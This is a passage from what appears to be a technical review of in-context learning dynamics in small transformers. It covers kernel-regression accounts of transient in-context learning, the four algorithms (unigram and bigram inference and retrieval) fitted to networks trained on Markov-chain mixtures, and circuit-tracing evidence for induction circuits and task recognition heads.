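| Form of memory | CIWL, through the shared parts | Pure IWL, on a direct path |
| Which forms first | ICL, because d is larger | The memory |
| Source of competition | A penalty added by hand | Loss that the memory has already removed |
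| Main simplifications | Chosen speeds, a chosen final advantage for CIWL, no attention or data | Interchangeable common pairs, orthogonal vectors, fixed value and output maps, gradients averaged over all data |

With their fixed maps, Musat and colleagues assume that each head writes into its own part of the residual stream. This is an important restriction because it excludes the competition for space that Singh and colleagues suspected in 2023. Their proof shows that a network that starts in the small space stays there, but not that one that starts elsewhere will move into it, although Musat and colleagues observed such movement in their experiments. They extend the result to MLPs and layer normalisation with further restrictions on those weights, and only sketch the case where the value maps are learned.

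The better model for a network probably depends on the type of memory the network builds. The two-layer attention-only network had only a weak direct path from query to label, so the shared route dominated. Networks with MLPs that were trained on few classes and few drawings developed much stronger pure IWL, so the equations of Musat and colleagues may describe them better.

### Transience without competing circuits

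Both models assume that separate circuits carry out the two strategies. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that a model with no circuits can gain and lose ICL. The model uses kernel regression, which predicts from a measure of similarity between a new input and the training inputs. This measure never changes, so the model can't develop new internal features or attention heads.

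The task is linear regression. Each context contains several examples of inputs x with outputs y = β·x plus noise, followed by a new x whose output the model must predict. Training draws the rule, the vector β, from a fixed set, which contains 16 rules in the main example. The memorising solution weights those rules by how well each fits the examples. The generalising solution estimates β from the examples by ridge regression, which also works for rules outside the training set.

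Turnbull and Simon found that the generalising solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. If we write the memorising solution as a sum of polynomial terms, the low-degree terms nearly reproduce the generalising solution. Kernel regression learns low-degree terms first. It learns the average rule from few training contexts, and with more it learns terms up to degree three and comes close to the generalising solution. With more still, higher-degree terms move its predictions towards the nearest training rule, so its error on new rules falls and later rises again. This is transience as the number of training contexts grows, rather than as training time increases. The theory agreed closely with experiments on up to 50,000 contexts, and Turnbull and Simon calculated its predictions for up to 10¹² contexts.

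They also used transformers to test the theory's claim that memorising depends on higher-order statistics of the set of training rules, beyond its mean and covariance. When they removed these statistics but kept the same number of rules, the transformers memorised much later. On this account, the number of rules matters less than how closely the set of rules resembles a Gaussian distribution.

A rise and fall in ICL therefore doesn't by itself show that two circuits are competing. The evidence for competition in Singh and colleagues' network comes from interventions, such as exchanging the first layer between checkpoints, which have no counterpart in kernel regression. The kernel theory also doesn't obviously explain why ICL forms more slowly when the network has nothing to memorise.

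The two accounts also differ on whether a learner can skip ICL. In kernel regression, the generalising solution is the low-degree part of the memorising one, so a model that learns the terms from low to high degree passes close to the generalising solution before it reaches the memorising one. The two-layer transformer learned CIWL at nearly the usual time even when Singh and colleagues blocked the attention that ICL needs.

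## Four algorithms for predicting a mixture of Markov chains

In the labelling task, the context always includes the right label, whereas in ordinary text it only makes some continuations more likely than others. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied a small version of this problem by training transformers to continue random sequences. Four algorithms accounted for nearly all of the networks' predictions. When the training data were moderately varied, the networks first learned to infer a sequence's rules from the context alone and later relied on rules stored in their weights. In-context learning (ICL) was therefore transient in this task too.

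### Sequences from a hidden chain

A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states. Its transition matrix T gives the probability T(i, j) of moving from state i to state j, so each row adds up to 1. Over a long run, the chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and these shares form its stationary distribution, π.

Park and colleagues drew K transition matrices over 10 states before training and kept them fixed. They drew each row from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1, which is uniform over all possible sets of ten probabilities. To make a training sequence, they picked one of the K chains at random and let it produce 512 states. The network had to predict each state from the ones before it, and no marker in the sequence identified the chain.

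The number of chains, K, which measures the diversity of the data, ranged from 4 to 2,048 in powers of two. The main network had two layers, each with attention heads and an MLP, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It trained for 107,978 steps on 128 new sequences per step, so it almost never saw the same sequence twice and could memorise only the chains, not individual sequences. Each chain's transition matrix has 90 free parameters, so the full set has 360 for K = 4 and about 184,000 for K = 2,048, compared with roughly 100,000 weights in a network of this size.

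The researchers tested each network on seen chains, taken from the training set, and on unseen chains, newly drawn in the same way. For each chain, they gave the network ten contexts of 400 states, one ending in each of the ten possible states. The network's ten predictions form the rows of an estimated transition matrix, which the researchers compared with the true one.

They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, it is

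KL(p‖q) = Σ p(j) ln[p(j)/q(j)]

where the sum runs over all states j. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as p gives more probability to states that q makes unlikely. Here p is a row of the network's matrix and q the same row of the true matrix. Park and colleagues averaged over the rows, weighting each by how often the true chain visits that state. We call this average the network's error.

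### Inference and retrieval

The network can predict the next state by estimating the chain's probabilities from the context, which Park and colleagues call inference. It can also use retrieval, identifying the likely training chain from the context and predicting from that chain's stored matrix. Either approach can use unigram statistics, which count how often each state occurs, or bigram statistics, which count how often one state follows another.

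Suppose the context has t states and ends in state i. Let n(j) be the number of times state j occurs, m(i, j) the number of moves from i to j, m(i) the number of moves out of i, and S the number of states. The two inference algorithms give state j the probability

unigram inference: P(j) = n(j)/t

bigram inference: P(j) = [m(i, j) + 1]/[m(i) + S]

The added 1 and S keep a transition that has not occurred yet from getting a probability of zero.

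Both retrieval algorithms average the stored matrices:

P(j) = Σ w(c) T_c(i, j), where w(c) is proportional to p(c) × L(c)

The sum runs over the training chains c. T_c is the matrix of chain c, p(c) is the probability of picking that chain in training, and L(c) measures how well it fits the context. The weights w(c) add up to 1. The algorithms differ only in L(c):

unigram retrieval: L(c) = the product of π_c(x) over all states x in the context

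bigram retrieval: L(c) = the product of T_c(x, y) over all moves from x to y in the context

Unigram retrieval ignores the order of the context when it identifies the chain, but it uses the current state to choose a row of the stored matrix. Unigram inference does not use the current state.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* uses the same task and other names for the four algorithms.

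| Algorithm | Name in Park and colleagues | Name in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Uni-Inf | 1-Gen |
| Bigram inference | Bi-Inf | 2-Gen |
| Unigram retrieval | Uni-Ret | 1-Mem |
| Bigram retrieval | Bi-Ret | 2-Mem |

The definitions are nearly identical. The main difference is that 1-Gen also adds 1 to each state's count.

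All four algorithms use the context, but only the two kinds of inference are ICL in the strict sense, because they need no information about the training chains. Retrieval uses the context to select among chains stored in the weights, whereas context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) uses the weights to select among possible answers in the context.

### One context, four predictions

Suppose a model trains equally often on two Markov chains with states A, B and C. Chain 1 moves from A to A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and chain 2 does so with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Both chains move from B or C to A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The model sees the context A B A B A C A and must predict the probability that B comes next.

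- **Unigram inference.** B is two of the seven states, so its probability is 2/7, or about 0.29.
- **Bigram inference.** The context leaves A three times, twice for B and once for C. With the added counts, the probability is (2 + 1)/(3 + 3) = 1/2.
- **Unigram retrieval.** Both chains spend about 47% of their time in A. Chain 1 spends about 43% in B and 10% in C, and chain 2 the reverse. The context has two Bs and one C, so it favours chain 1 by 0.43/0.10, or about 4.3 to 1. Chain 1 gets a weight of 0.81, and the probability of B is 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.1, or about 0.67.
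- **Bigram retrieval.** The moves from B and C fit both chains equally well. Each move from A to B favours chain 1 by 8 to 1, and the move from A to C favours chain 2 by 8 to 1, which leaves chain 1 ahead by 8 to 1. Its weight is 8/9, and the probability of B is about 0.72.

Retrieval gives sharper predictions because it only has to decide between two known chains, which is also why it eventually does better on the training data. In the full task, retrieval has to distinguish K chains, while inference has to estimate 90 probabilities from the context. By a standard approximation, the sampling error of inference after 400 states is about 90/(2 × 400), or 0.11. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that, with K = 128, bigram retrieval approaches its best performance after about 100 states and unigram retrieval after about 1,000. Bigram inference needs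 about 10,000 states to become comparable to bigram retrieval, far more than any training sequence contains.

### Two tests for four algorithms

To tell which algorithm a network resembled, Park and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they shuffled the context and measured how much the network's error rose. Shuffling preserves how often each state occurs but destroys the information about which state follows which. They then divided this rise by the error of a predictor that uses only the chain's stationary distribution. A score near 0 means the network ignores order, and a score near 1 means it depends heavily on order.

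Shuffling the example context can give A A C B B A A. The unigram algorithms still give B probabilities of 0.29 and 0.67. But A is now followed twice by A and once by C, so bigram inference lowers the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.17. Bigram retrieval now favours chain 2 by 8 to 1 and lowers the probability of B from 0.72 to 0.18.

The other test measures whether the network's predictions lean towards the training chains. Park and colleagues drew a second set of K random chains that played no part in training. They gave the network a sequence from a chain in neither set and found the chain in each set that was closest to the network's estimated matrix. The score is

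1 − (KL divergence from the closest training chain)/(KL divergence from the closest chain in the second set)

with negative values set to 0. Inference uses nothing from the training chains, so on average its estimates are about equally close to both sets and the score is near 0. If a network predicts from a single stored chain, the score is 1. The test is less sensitive when retrieval spreads its weight over many chains, because their average may not be close to any one of them.

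### Which algorithm appears when

Each combination of K and training time gives a pair of scores, and a plot of these scores divides into four regions, which Park and colleagues call algorithmic phases. In each phase, one of the four algorithms also made the predictions closest to the network's. The table shows the order of the phases at three values of K.

| Number of training chains | Order of algorithms during training |
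|---|---|
| 4 | Unigram inference, unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval |
| 64 | Unigram inference, bigram inference, bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | Unigram inference, bigram inference |

In every run, a bigram algorithm appeared only after a unigram one. With 4 chains, the network never used bigram inference, so it predicted seen chains well and unseen ones poorly. With 2,048 chains, bigram retrieval did not noticeably appear before training ended. Transience occurred mostly with 32 to 1,024 chains.

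At step 839, the error on seen chains rose slightly as diversity (K) increased, since there was more to learn. The error on unseen chains fell slowly until K reached 64 and then dropped abruptly. Above 64 chains, the network did almost equally well on both.

In the run with 128 chains, the errors on seen and unseen chains both fell suddenly at about step 600, when bigram inference appeared. The error on seen chains then kept falling slowly, while the error on unseen chains began to rise. Singh and colleagues had found the same combination in 12-layer networks in 2023.

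Park and colleagues also gave their networks a context that repeated the cycle 0, 1, 2, which their random chains were extremely unlikely to produce. A network in the unigram inference phase predicted the same distribution whatever the last state was. In the bigram inference phase, the network continued the cycle with 100% accuracy. By the bigram retrieval phase, it had switched to predicting from the training chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one third.

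The two tests leave the beginning of training less clear. They suggest that networks with a medium K start closer to retrieval, move to inference and then return to retrieval, but Park and colleagues' weighted fit for K = 64 starts with unigram inference. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* offers a possible reason for such ambiguity. When K is large, both unigram algorithms make nearly uniform predictions, so a network can resemble both at once.

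That paper otherwise reproduced the phases more directly, by measuring the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each algorithm, averaged over seen and unseen chains. The training loss also plateaued near the losses of particular algorithms. These results make it less likely that the phases are an artifact of the two tests that Park and colleagues designed.

### Fitting a weighted mix

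Sorting networks into phases hides what happens in between. To follow the change from one algorithm to another, Park and colleagues approximated each network's predictions by a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. They call this method linear interpolation of algorithms. For each saved checkpoint, it finds the four weights w(a) that minimise the average of

[P_network − Σ w(a) P_a]²

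over many contexts from seen chains. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the algorithms can't cancel each other out. In the example, a network that gave B a probability of 0.61 would match an equal mix of bigram inference (0.50) and bigram retrieval (0.72). Many other mixes would match too, so the method needs a large number of contexts to settle the weights. Park and colleagues used 300 sampled chains.

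The fit was close, with a squared error of about 0.001 in most settings. It was least exact at the boundaries between phases, where a network would be combining two algorithms, but the error there was still only about 0.005.

With 64 chains, the weight moved from unigram inference to bigram inference and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to bigram retrieval. The weights can also show changes that are hard to see in the loss. In a run with 128 chains and learned position vectors, unigram retrieval dominated for a long time before either bigram algorithm took over, yet the error on seen chains fell smoothly throughout.

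The fit describes the handover but doesn't explain its timing, because Park and colleagues fitted new weights at every checkpoint. In a follow-up, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, several of the same researchers replaced the free weights with a formula. For a choice between a memorising and a generalising algorithm, the weight on memorising is

1/(1 + exp(−η)), where η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

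Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising algorithm's loss is, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each algorithm needs. η expresses a trade-off between fit and complexity, and memorising takes over once the first term of η exceeds ΔC.

The formula's only free constants are α, γ and one that sets how strongly complexity counts. The researchers fitted them across 11 training runs. On a simplified Markov task where only the frequencies of states matter, the predicted weights had a correlation of 0.99 with a measure of how close the network was to each algorithm. The formula also implies that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with K, which the experiments largely confirmed. The researchers have not applied the formula to all four algorithms, but they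 expect the extension to be straightforward.

### Predicting performance on unseen chains

Park and colleagues fitted the weights only on seen chains, so applying them to unseen chains is a strong test. They used the same weights to combine the four algorithms' predictions on sequences from unseen chains, then compared the result with the network's actual error.

With 64 chains, the mix correctly predicted that the error would drop when bigram inference took over and rise again as bigram retrieval replaced it. With 128 chains and learned position vectors, it predicted sudden changes on unseen chains that were barely visible on seen ones.

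The three-state example shows why one change in the weights has such different effects. Suppose a network has moved some of its weight from bigram inference to bigram retrieval, and a long context comes from an unseen chain whose probabilities after A are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Inference estimates these probabilities almost exactly. Retrieval converges on chain 1, the closer of the two stored chains, and predicts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

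| Weight on retrieval | Predicted probability of B | Error after A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

If the context came from chain 1, the same shift would slightly reduce the error, because retrieval would remove the sampling noise in the estimates. Training uses only seen chains, so every step towards retrieval lowers the training loss, and the added error on unseen chains has no effect on training. This is Park and colleagues' behavioural account of transience, in which an algorithm that does better on the training data but takes longer to learn slowly replaces the one that generalises.

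The networks consistently did slightly better on unseen chains than the fitted weights predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that a network may use retrieval more on sequences from seen chains than on unfamiliar ones. The fit can't represent this because it uses the same weights for every sequence. If so, the network keeps some of its ability to infer unfamiliar chains and uses it selectively.

### When more context makes retrieval worse

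More context helps inference on any chain and retrieval on seen chains. On unseen chains, Park and colleagues found that more context usually made retrieval worse, even though a longer context should identify the closest stored chain more reliably.

The closest chain can predict worse than an average of all the chains. For the unseen chain from the previous example, retrieval with very little context gives chains 1 and 2 about equal weight. It predicts 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 after A, close to the true 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, with an error of only about 0.006. But each visit to A slightly favours chain 1 on average, so the typical odds of chain 1 over chain 2 are about 8 to 1 after 10 visits and about a billion to one after 100. Retrieval then predicts from chain 1 alone, and the error rises to 0.24.

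This happens more often when chains have many states. A two-state chain has only two free parameters, so one of many training chains will probably be close to any new chain. With ten states, a training chain has to match ten rows to be close. For rows drawn as in this task, the expected KL divergence of one random row from another is 0.9, while that of a uniform row from a random one is about 0.53. The closest training chain does better than a random chain, but not necessarily better than the average.

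To check this, Park and colleagues drew new chains and compared each with the closest member of a large set and with the average of the distribution. As the number of states grew, the divergence from the closest member rose much faster than the divergence from the average. The size of the set had only a mild effect. For the chains in their main task, choosing the closest stored matrix was worse than averaging all of them.

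The same effect can make a network's error rise and then fall as the context grows. This happened on unseen chains at step 26,357 of training with 16 chains. According to Park and colleagues, a similar curve at 32 chains arises because the network mostly uses bigram retrieval when the context is short, which leads it to the wrong chain, and recovers by using unigram inference when the context is long. Weights fitted to the mix of algorithms at one context length may therefore not hold at another.

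### What a fit to outputs leaves open

A close fit shows that the four algorithms can reproduce a network's predictions, but not that the network contains four circuits or combines their outputs in this way. A transformer's components add their contributions as logits, whereas the fit averages probabilities. For the context A B A B A C A, an equal average of the probabilities from bigram inference and bigram retrieval gives B a probability of 0.611, while averaging their logits gives 0.617. Results this close make it hard to distinguish the two calculations by a small fitting error. A single circuit that gradually changes could also produce a similar curve.

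A weight of zero also doesn't mean that a circuit is gone. In the two-layer labelling network, the second layer could still support ICL after ICL had vanished from the network's behaviour. Park and colleagues ask whether the circuit for bigram inference in their own networks survives unused after bigram retrieval takes over, and whether it forms at low K without ever showing in the outputs.

This limitation applies to behavioural evidence in general. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs have identical probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit does so within about 17 trials. They also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number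 of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

A network can also make the same prediction from different inferences about the chain. In the worked example, bigram retrieval gives B a probability of 0.72 by combining two chains, neither of which has that probability. A network that had settled on a single chain with a probability of 0.72 would predict the same. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) proposes a method that can separate such cases using only the network's outputs. The method has the network continue a sequence many times and estimates a transition matrix from each continuation. If the network is weighing the two chains, most continuations should move from A to B about 80% of the time and the rest about 10%. If the network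 has settled on a single chain, nearly all should do so about 72% of the time. The effect of data diversity and the transience of ICL both still appeared with this method, so they do not depend on comparing one prediction at a time. The method does not show which components make the inference.

A separate worry is that the fitting procedure would find phases whatever algorithms it used. Park and colleagues tested this by replacing their four with arbitrary ones:

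- a fixed random transition matrix
- a fixed random distribution over states
- equal probabilities for the even states and zero for the odd ones
- a prediction that the next state is always 0

The weights on the arbitrary algorithms stayed roughly constant during training, and no phases appeared. When the researchers fitted all eight algorithms together, the arbitrary ones got almost no weight and the original phases returned.

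This check shows that the method can reject bad candidates, but choosing between plausible ones is much harder. Park and colleagues also considered two closer alternatives, which identify a training chain and then predict from its stationary distribution. Neither contributed much, although the one that identifies the chain from unigrams got a small weight that overlapped with unigram inference, especially when K was large. Algorithms with similar predictions can therefore share weight in ways that are weak evidence about the network. Park and colleagues also examined attention maps and MLP neurons, which were consistent with the four algorithms, but left causal tests of the circuits to future work.

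## The circuits behind the four Markov-chain algorithms

In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. A network that predicts from state counts has to collect the states of the context at one position. Predicting from transition counts also requires joining each state to the one before it. Park and colleagues looked for these steps in the attention patterns of their two-layer networks, and for stored chains in the MLP neurons. Gibson, Cui and Reddy intervened on the connections between components and traced one circuit for each algorithm in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.

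### Attention at three points in training

Park and colleagues trained a network on K = 64 chains and gave it one attention head per layer, so that several heads could not divide the work. They plotted its attention at three points in training.

| Training step | Closest algorithm | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Unigram inference | Most of the context | Most of the context |
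| 855 | Bigram inference | The previous state | States that followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| 110,133 | Bigram retrieval | The previous state and, more weakly, the current one | The whole context, about evenly |

The pattern at step 855 is that of an induction circuit. By step 110,133, the second layer no longer selects particular positions. Park and colleagues suggest that the first layer now passes on transitions and the second layer counts them.

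Evenly spread attention is weak evidence for any particular computation. The second layer spread its attention about evenly during unigram inference and bigram retrieval, but also before training, when it computed nothing useful. The attention maps also don't show which layer computes the state frequencies at step 189, since both layers attend widely.

Park and colleagues then examined attention maps in networks that were changing from one algorithm to another. A weighted mix of the maps from two successive phases closely matched the maps during the transition. This agrees with their weighted fit to the network's predictions and has the same limitation, since a single head that gradually changes its attention would produce the same intermediate maps.

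### Looking for stored chains in the neurons

Retrieval also requires the network to store the transition matrices of the training chains. Park and colleagues looked for them in the 256 neurons of the second layer's MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Passing this vector through the final normalisation, the output matrix and a softmax gives the next-state distribution that the neuron promotes.

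The researchers randomly chose 100 rows from the training matrices and, for each row, found the neuron whose distribution had the lowest KL divergence from it. They repeated this with chains the network had never seen and with an untrained network, whose average divergence was 0.34.

| Training chains (K) | Rows to store | Divergence for seen chains | Divergence for unseen chains |
|---|---|---|---|
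| 4 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 640 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 20,480 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

At K = 4, the neurons match seen chains about twice as closely as unseen ones, which is good evidence that some neurons store particular rows. During training, this gap widened when the network entered the bigram retrieval phase.

The result at K = 64 is much weaker. The trained network reaches a divergence of 0.11 on its training chains and 0.13 on chains it never saw, compared with 0.34 for the untrained network. Only 0.02 of the improvement is therefore specific to the training chains. Yet this network had moved to bigram retrieval, so it must have stored a good deal about those chains.

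The method probably misses most of what the network stores at K = 64, because 640 rows can't each have their own neuron when there are only 256. Park and colleagues think the network spreads each row over several neurons, in superposition. As K increased, more neurons were active at once, and reconstructing a row required a weighted sum of more neurons. The gap is small at K = 2,048, where the network uses bigram inference, as we would expect if it stored no chains. But the gap is also small at K = 64, so a small gap doesn't show whether the network stores no chains or spreads them over many neurons.

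Park and colleagues call their mechanistic evidence preliminary.

### Cutting one connection at a time

Gibson and colleagues trained a similar network on sequences of 256 states. They began by summarising its attention in a few numbers:

- the share of attention that a layer gives to the previous state
- the share that it gives to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state
- the effective number of positions it attends to, which is 1 if all the attention goes to one position and 256 if it is spread evenly

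These numbers divide training into the same phases as the network's predictions do. When a network starts to use either bigram algorithm, the first layer's attention to the previous state rises sharply. Only the second layer's attention distinguishes the two algorithms, since it is concentrated on matching positions in bigram inference and spread across the context in bigram retrieval.

The researchers then traced the circuits. Each component in a transformer reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so the network can be drawn as a graph of connections between components. They treated the queries, keys and values of each attention layer separately, which gave 23 connections, and tested these as follows.

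1. Run the network on 512 sequences and save the vector that passes along each connection.
2. Run it again with one connection's vector replaced by its average over the 512 sequences.
3. Measure how far the predictions move from the original ones, using the KL divergence.
4. Keep the connection if its normalised effect is greater than 0.25.
5. Replace all the discarded connections at once and check that the remaining circuit still makes similar predictions.
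6. Add or remove further connections to see whether the circuit lacks something or includes something it doesn't need.

This applies mean ablation to a single connection, so a component that feeds several others can lose its effect on one while keeping its effect on the rest.

Single ablations can miss connections that carry the same information, so the last two steps guard against this. Based on these checks, the researchers removed two connections and added two others across the four circuits.

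| Algorithm | First-layer attention | First MLP | Second-layer attention | Second MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Averages the states in the context | Turns the state frequencies into a prediction | Not needed | Not needed |
| Unigram retrieval | Averages the states in the context | Combines the frequencies with the current state | Contributes directly to the output | Helps retrieve the stored probabilities |
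| Bigram inference | Fetches the previous state | Encodes the pair of states | Finds matching pairs and averages them | Turns the average into a prediction |
| Bigram retrieval | Fetches the previous state | Encodes the pair of states | Averages all the pairs | Retrieves the stored probabilities for the current state |

The circuits match the definitions of the algorithms where those definitions imply a clear result. For example, cutting the connections that carry the current state has almost no effect on unigram inference but does affect unigram retrieval.

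The two bigram algorithms need one attention layer to form pairs and another to collect them. When Gibson and colleagues trained a network with only one layer, neither bigram phase appeared.

### The induction circuit for bigram inference

The induction circuit in these networks has to estimate probabilities, not just copy a label as in the labelling task. It handles the context A B A B A C A as follows.

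1. The first layer attends to the previous state and writes it into directions of the residual stream that the current state doesn't use. The vector at the first B now represents "B, preceded by A".
2. The first MLP re-encodes this pair.
3. The second layer forms a query from the final A and matches it with keys that mean "preceded by A". Its attention goes to B, B and C.
4. It averages what it finds there, which gives two thirds B and one third C.
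5. The second MLP turns this average into scores for the possible next states.

The scores have to be logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, but attention can only form weighted averages. An MLP after the second attention layer can calculate the logarithms.

Descriptions of induction circuits usually leave out the first MLP. In the traced network, the second layer's queries, its keys and the information it averages all depended mainly on this MLP. Attention-only networks can form induction circuits, so the MLP isn't essential. Gibson and colleagues regard the two arrangements as functionally equivalent and suggest that the MLP may clean up the pair information.

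The matching doesn't have to be all or nothing. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer without MLPs. When the next state depends only on the current state i, and the sequence has no special starting token, their formula becomes

P(j) = [w · m(i, j) + r(j)] / [w · m(i) + r]

As before, m(i, j) counts moves from i to j and m(i) counts all moves out of i. We write r(j) for the number of moves into j from states other than i, and r for the sum of r(j) over all j. The weight w measures how strongly the second layer favors a match. In A B A B A C A, the probability of B after the final A is 2w/(3w + 3). With w = 1, matches have no effect and the probability is 1/3, the share of Bs among the six states after the first. It rises to 0.61 with w = 10 and approaches 2/3, the share of moves from A that lead to B, as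 w grows.

One circuit can move gradually from counting states to counting transitions as its matching strengthens. A starting token gives the head another place to attend, which adds a constant to every count, much like the added 1 in the formula for bigram inference. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in trained transformers, including standard ones. Their experiments drew a new rule for every sequence, so the networks had no fixed set of chains to retrieve.

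### The task recognition head

In bigram retrieval, the second layer averages over the context without looking for matches. Gibson and colleagues call this three-step circuit a task recognition head, where a task means predicting sequences from one particular chain.

1. **Encode.** At each position i, the first attention layer and the first MLP turn the previous state and the current state into a vector, λ(s(i−1), s(i)).
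2. **Average.** The second attention layer averages these vectors over the context to form a task vector, φ.
3. **Decode.** The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next state.

For a context of n states, the calculation is

φ(n) = (1/n) Σ λ(s(i−1), s(i))

prediction = ψ(s(n), φ(n))

where λ is the encoder and ψ the decoder.

An average like this can hold the information that bigram retrieval needs. To weight the training chains, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that each chain assigns to the transitions in the context. The logarithm of that product is a sum with one term per transition, and the average is that sum divided by n.

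In the earlier three-state example, chain 1 moves from A to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.1, while chain 2 has these reversed. All other transition probabilities are the same in both chains. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number for each transition, the logarithm of how much more likely chain 1 is to make it than chain 2. This is ln 8, or about 2.08, for A to B, −2.08 for A to C, and 0 for every other transition. The context A B A B A C A has six transitions, and their average is 2.08/6, or about 0.35. Multiplying the average by six gives ln 8, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of chain 1. The decoder can then combine the two stored rows for A with weights of 8/9 and 1/9, which gives B a probability of about 0.72, as bigram retrieval requires.

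A trained network doesn't have to use this code. With more chains than dimensions, it would have to compress the code, and the decoder would need another way to estimate the context length.

### Why the pair encoding must be nonlinear

A linear encoding of a pair is the sum of a vector for the previous state and a vector for the current state. Averaging these sums over a long context gives the average previous-state vector plus the average current-state vector. Both averages depend only on how often each state occurs, so the information about transitions is lost.

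The long repeating sequences A B C A B C... and A C B A C B... have no transition in common, but every state occurs a third of the time in both, so any linear encoding gives them the same task vector. An encoding can distinguish them if one of its entries is 1 for the pair A, B and 0 for every other pair, because that entry averages 1/3 in the first sequence and 0 in the second. Adding a number for the previous state to a number for the current state can't produce this entry, because its value depends on the combination.

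An MLP can represent such combinations, and the first MLP is where the circuit needs it, between the two attention layers. A two-layer attention-only network can therefore build an induction circuit for bigram inference but not a task recognition head of this kind. The decoder also has to be nonlinear, because the same current state must lead to different predictions for different chains.

### Replacing one task vector with another

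Gibson and colleagues tested the circuit by activation patching in a network trained on 128 chains. They ran the network on a sequence from chain B and saved the output of the second attention layer at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from chain A, replacing that layer's output with the saved version.

After the patch, the network's predictions followed chain B's transition matrix but used the row for the current state in chain A's sequence. The researchers checked this by comparing the predictions with those of an ideal predictor that identified the chain from one sequence and took the current state from the other. The second MLP therefore gets the chain from the task vector and the current state from somewhere else, as in the formula. This is stronger evidence than ablation, because the patch produced one specific, predicted change in behaviour instead of general damage.

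The same experiment worked for unigram retrieval when the researchers replaced the output of the first attention layer. That algorithm also seems to use a task vector, but one built from state frequencies instead of pairs.

The researchers also examined what the task vectors contain. In a network with 64 chains, they projected the vectors onto a plane using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. Early in training, the vectors formed diffuse clouds. Later, the vectors from each chain formed their own cluster.

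The researchers also estimated how much information the task vector carries about which chain produced the sequence. Identifying one of K equally likely chains takes log₂ K bits, which is 5 bits for 32 chains and 7 for 128. The estimate rose towards this limit during training.

The researchers estimated this information instead of measuring it directly from task vectors. They recorded the first MLP's output for each of the 100 possible pairs of states, assumed that the second layer would average these outputs evenly, and calculated how well the averages would distinguish the chains. At K = 64, the estimate fell late in training. They think this was probably an artefact of the method and left that curve out of their plot. The patching result doesn't depend on these assumptions.

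### Chain identity or transition counts

A task vector that lets the network identify a chain could contain the context's transition counts, in which case the second MLP would have to work out which chain they fit. Or it could already represent how likely each training chain is.

Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read the chain's identity and the transition counts from the network's task vectors. Each is informative about the other, so a decoder might succeed at both even if the vectors represented only one. The team therefore also trained two sets of artificial task vectors, one optimised to identify the chain and the other to represent the counts.

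At every network width and value of K tested, the transition counts were harder to read from the network's vectors than from artificial vectors optimised only to identify the chain. When K was small enough for the width, the chain's identity was easier to read from the network's vectors than from artificial vectors optimised to hold the counts. The task vector in bigram retrieval therefore appears to represent the likely chains and little else about the transitions.

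### Where the traced circuit is incomplete

The clean circuit for bigram retrieval comes from a network trained on 32 chains, and the one for bigram inference from a network trained on 1,024. The 32-chain network went from unigram inference to unigram retrieval, then to bigram retrieval, without using bigram inference, so comparing the two circuits doesn't show one network before and after a handover.

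At K = 64 and K = 128, the network's predictions became much less accurate when Gibson and colleagues cut every connection outside the traced circuit for bigram retrieval, and restoring connections helped only gradually. Patching the task vector still changed the predictions as expected at both values of K, so the steps of encoding, averaging and decoding seem to carry over. However, the components in these networks depend on each other in ways that the traced circuit omits.

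This gap matters because networks that first infer and later retrieve occur at these intermediate values of K. The best evidence about the handover comes from following individual networks through training. In Park and colleagues' network with 64 chains, and in Gibson and colleagues' attention measurements, the first layer keeps attending to the previous state while the second layer's attention shifts from selective to diffuse.

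### A task vector can also support inference

The task recognition head doesn't have to rely on stored chains. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version without attention. It gives the first MLP each pair of neighbouring states directly, averages the outputs with equal weights, and passes the average and the current state to a second MLP. This network can't form an induction circuit because it cannot attend selectively.

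With few training chains, the minimal network memorised them. It reached a lower training loss than bigram inference but did poorly on unseen chains. As the number of training chains, K, increased, its losses on both seen and unseen chains approached that of bigram inference, as long as the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions, the square of the number of states.

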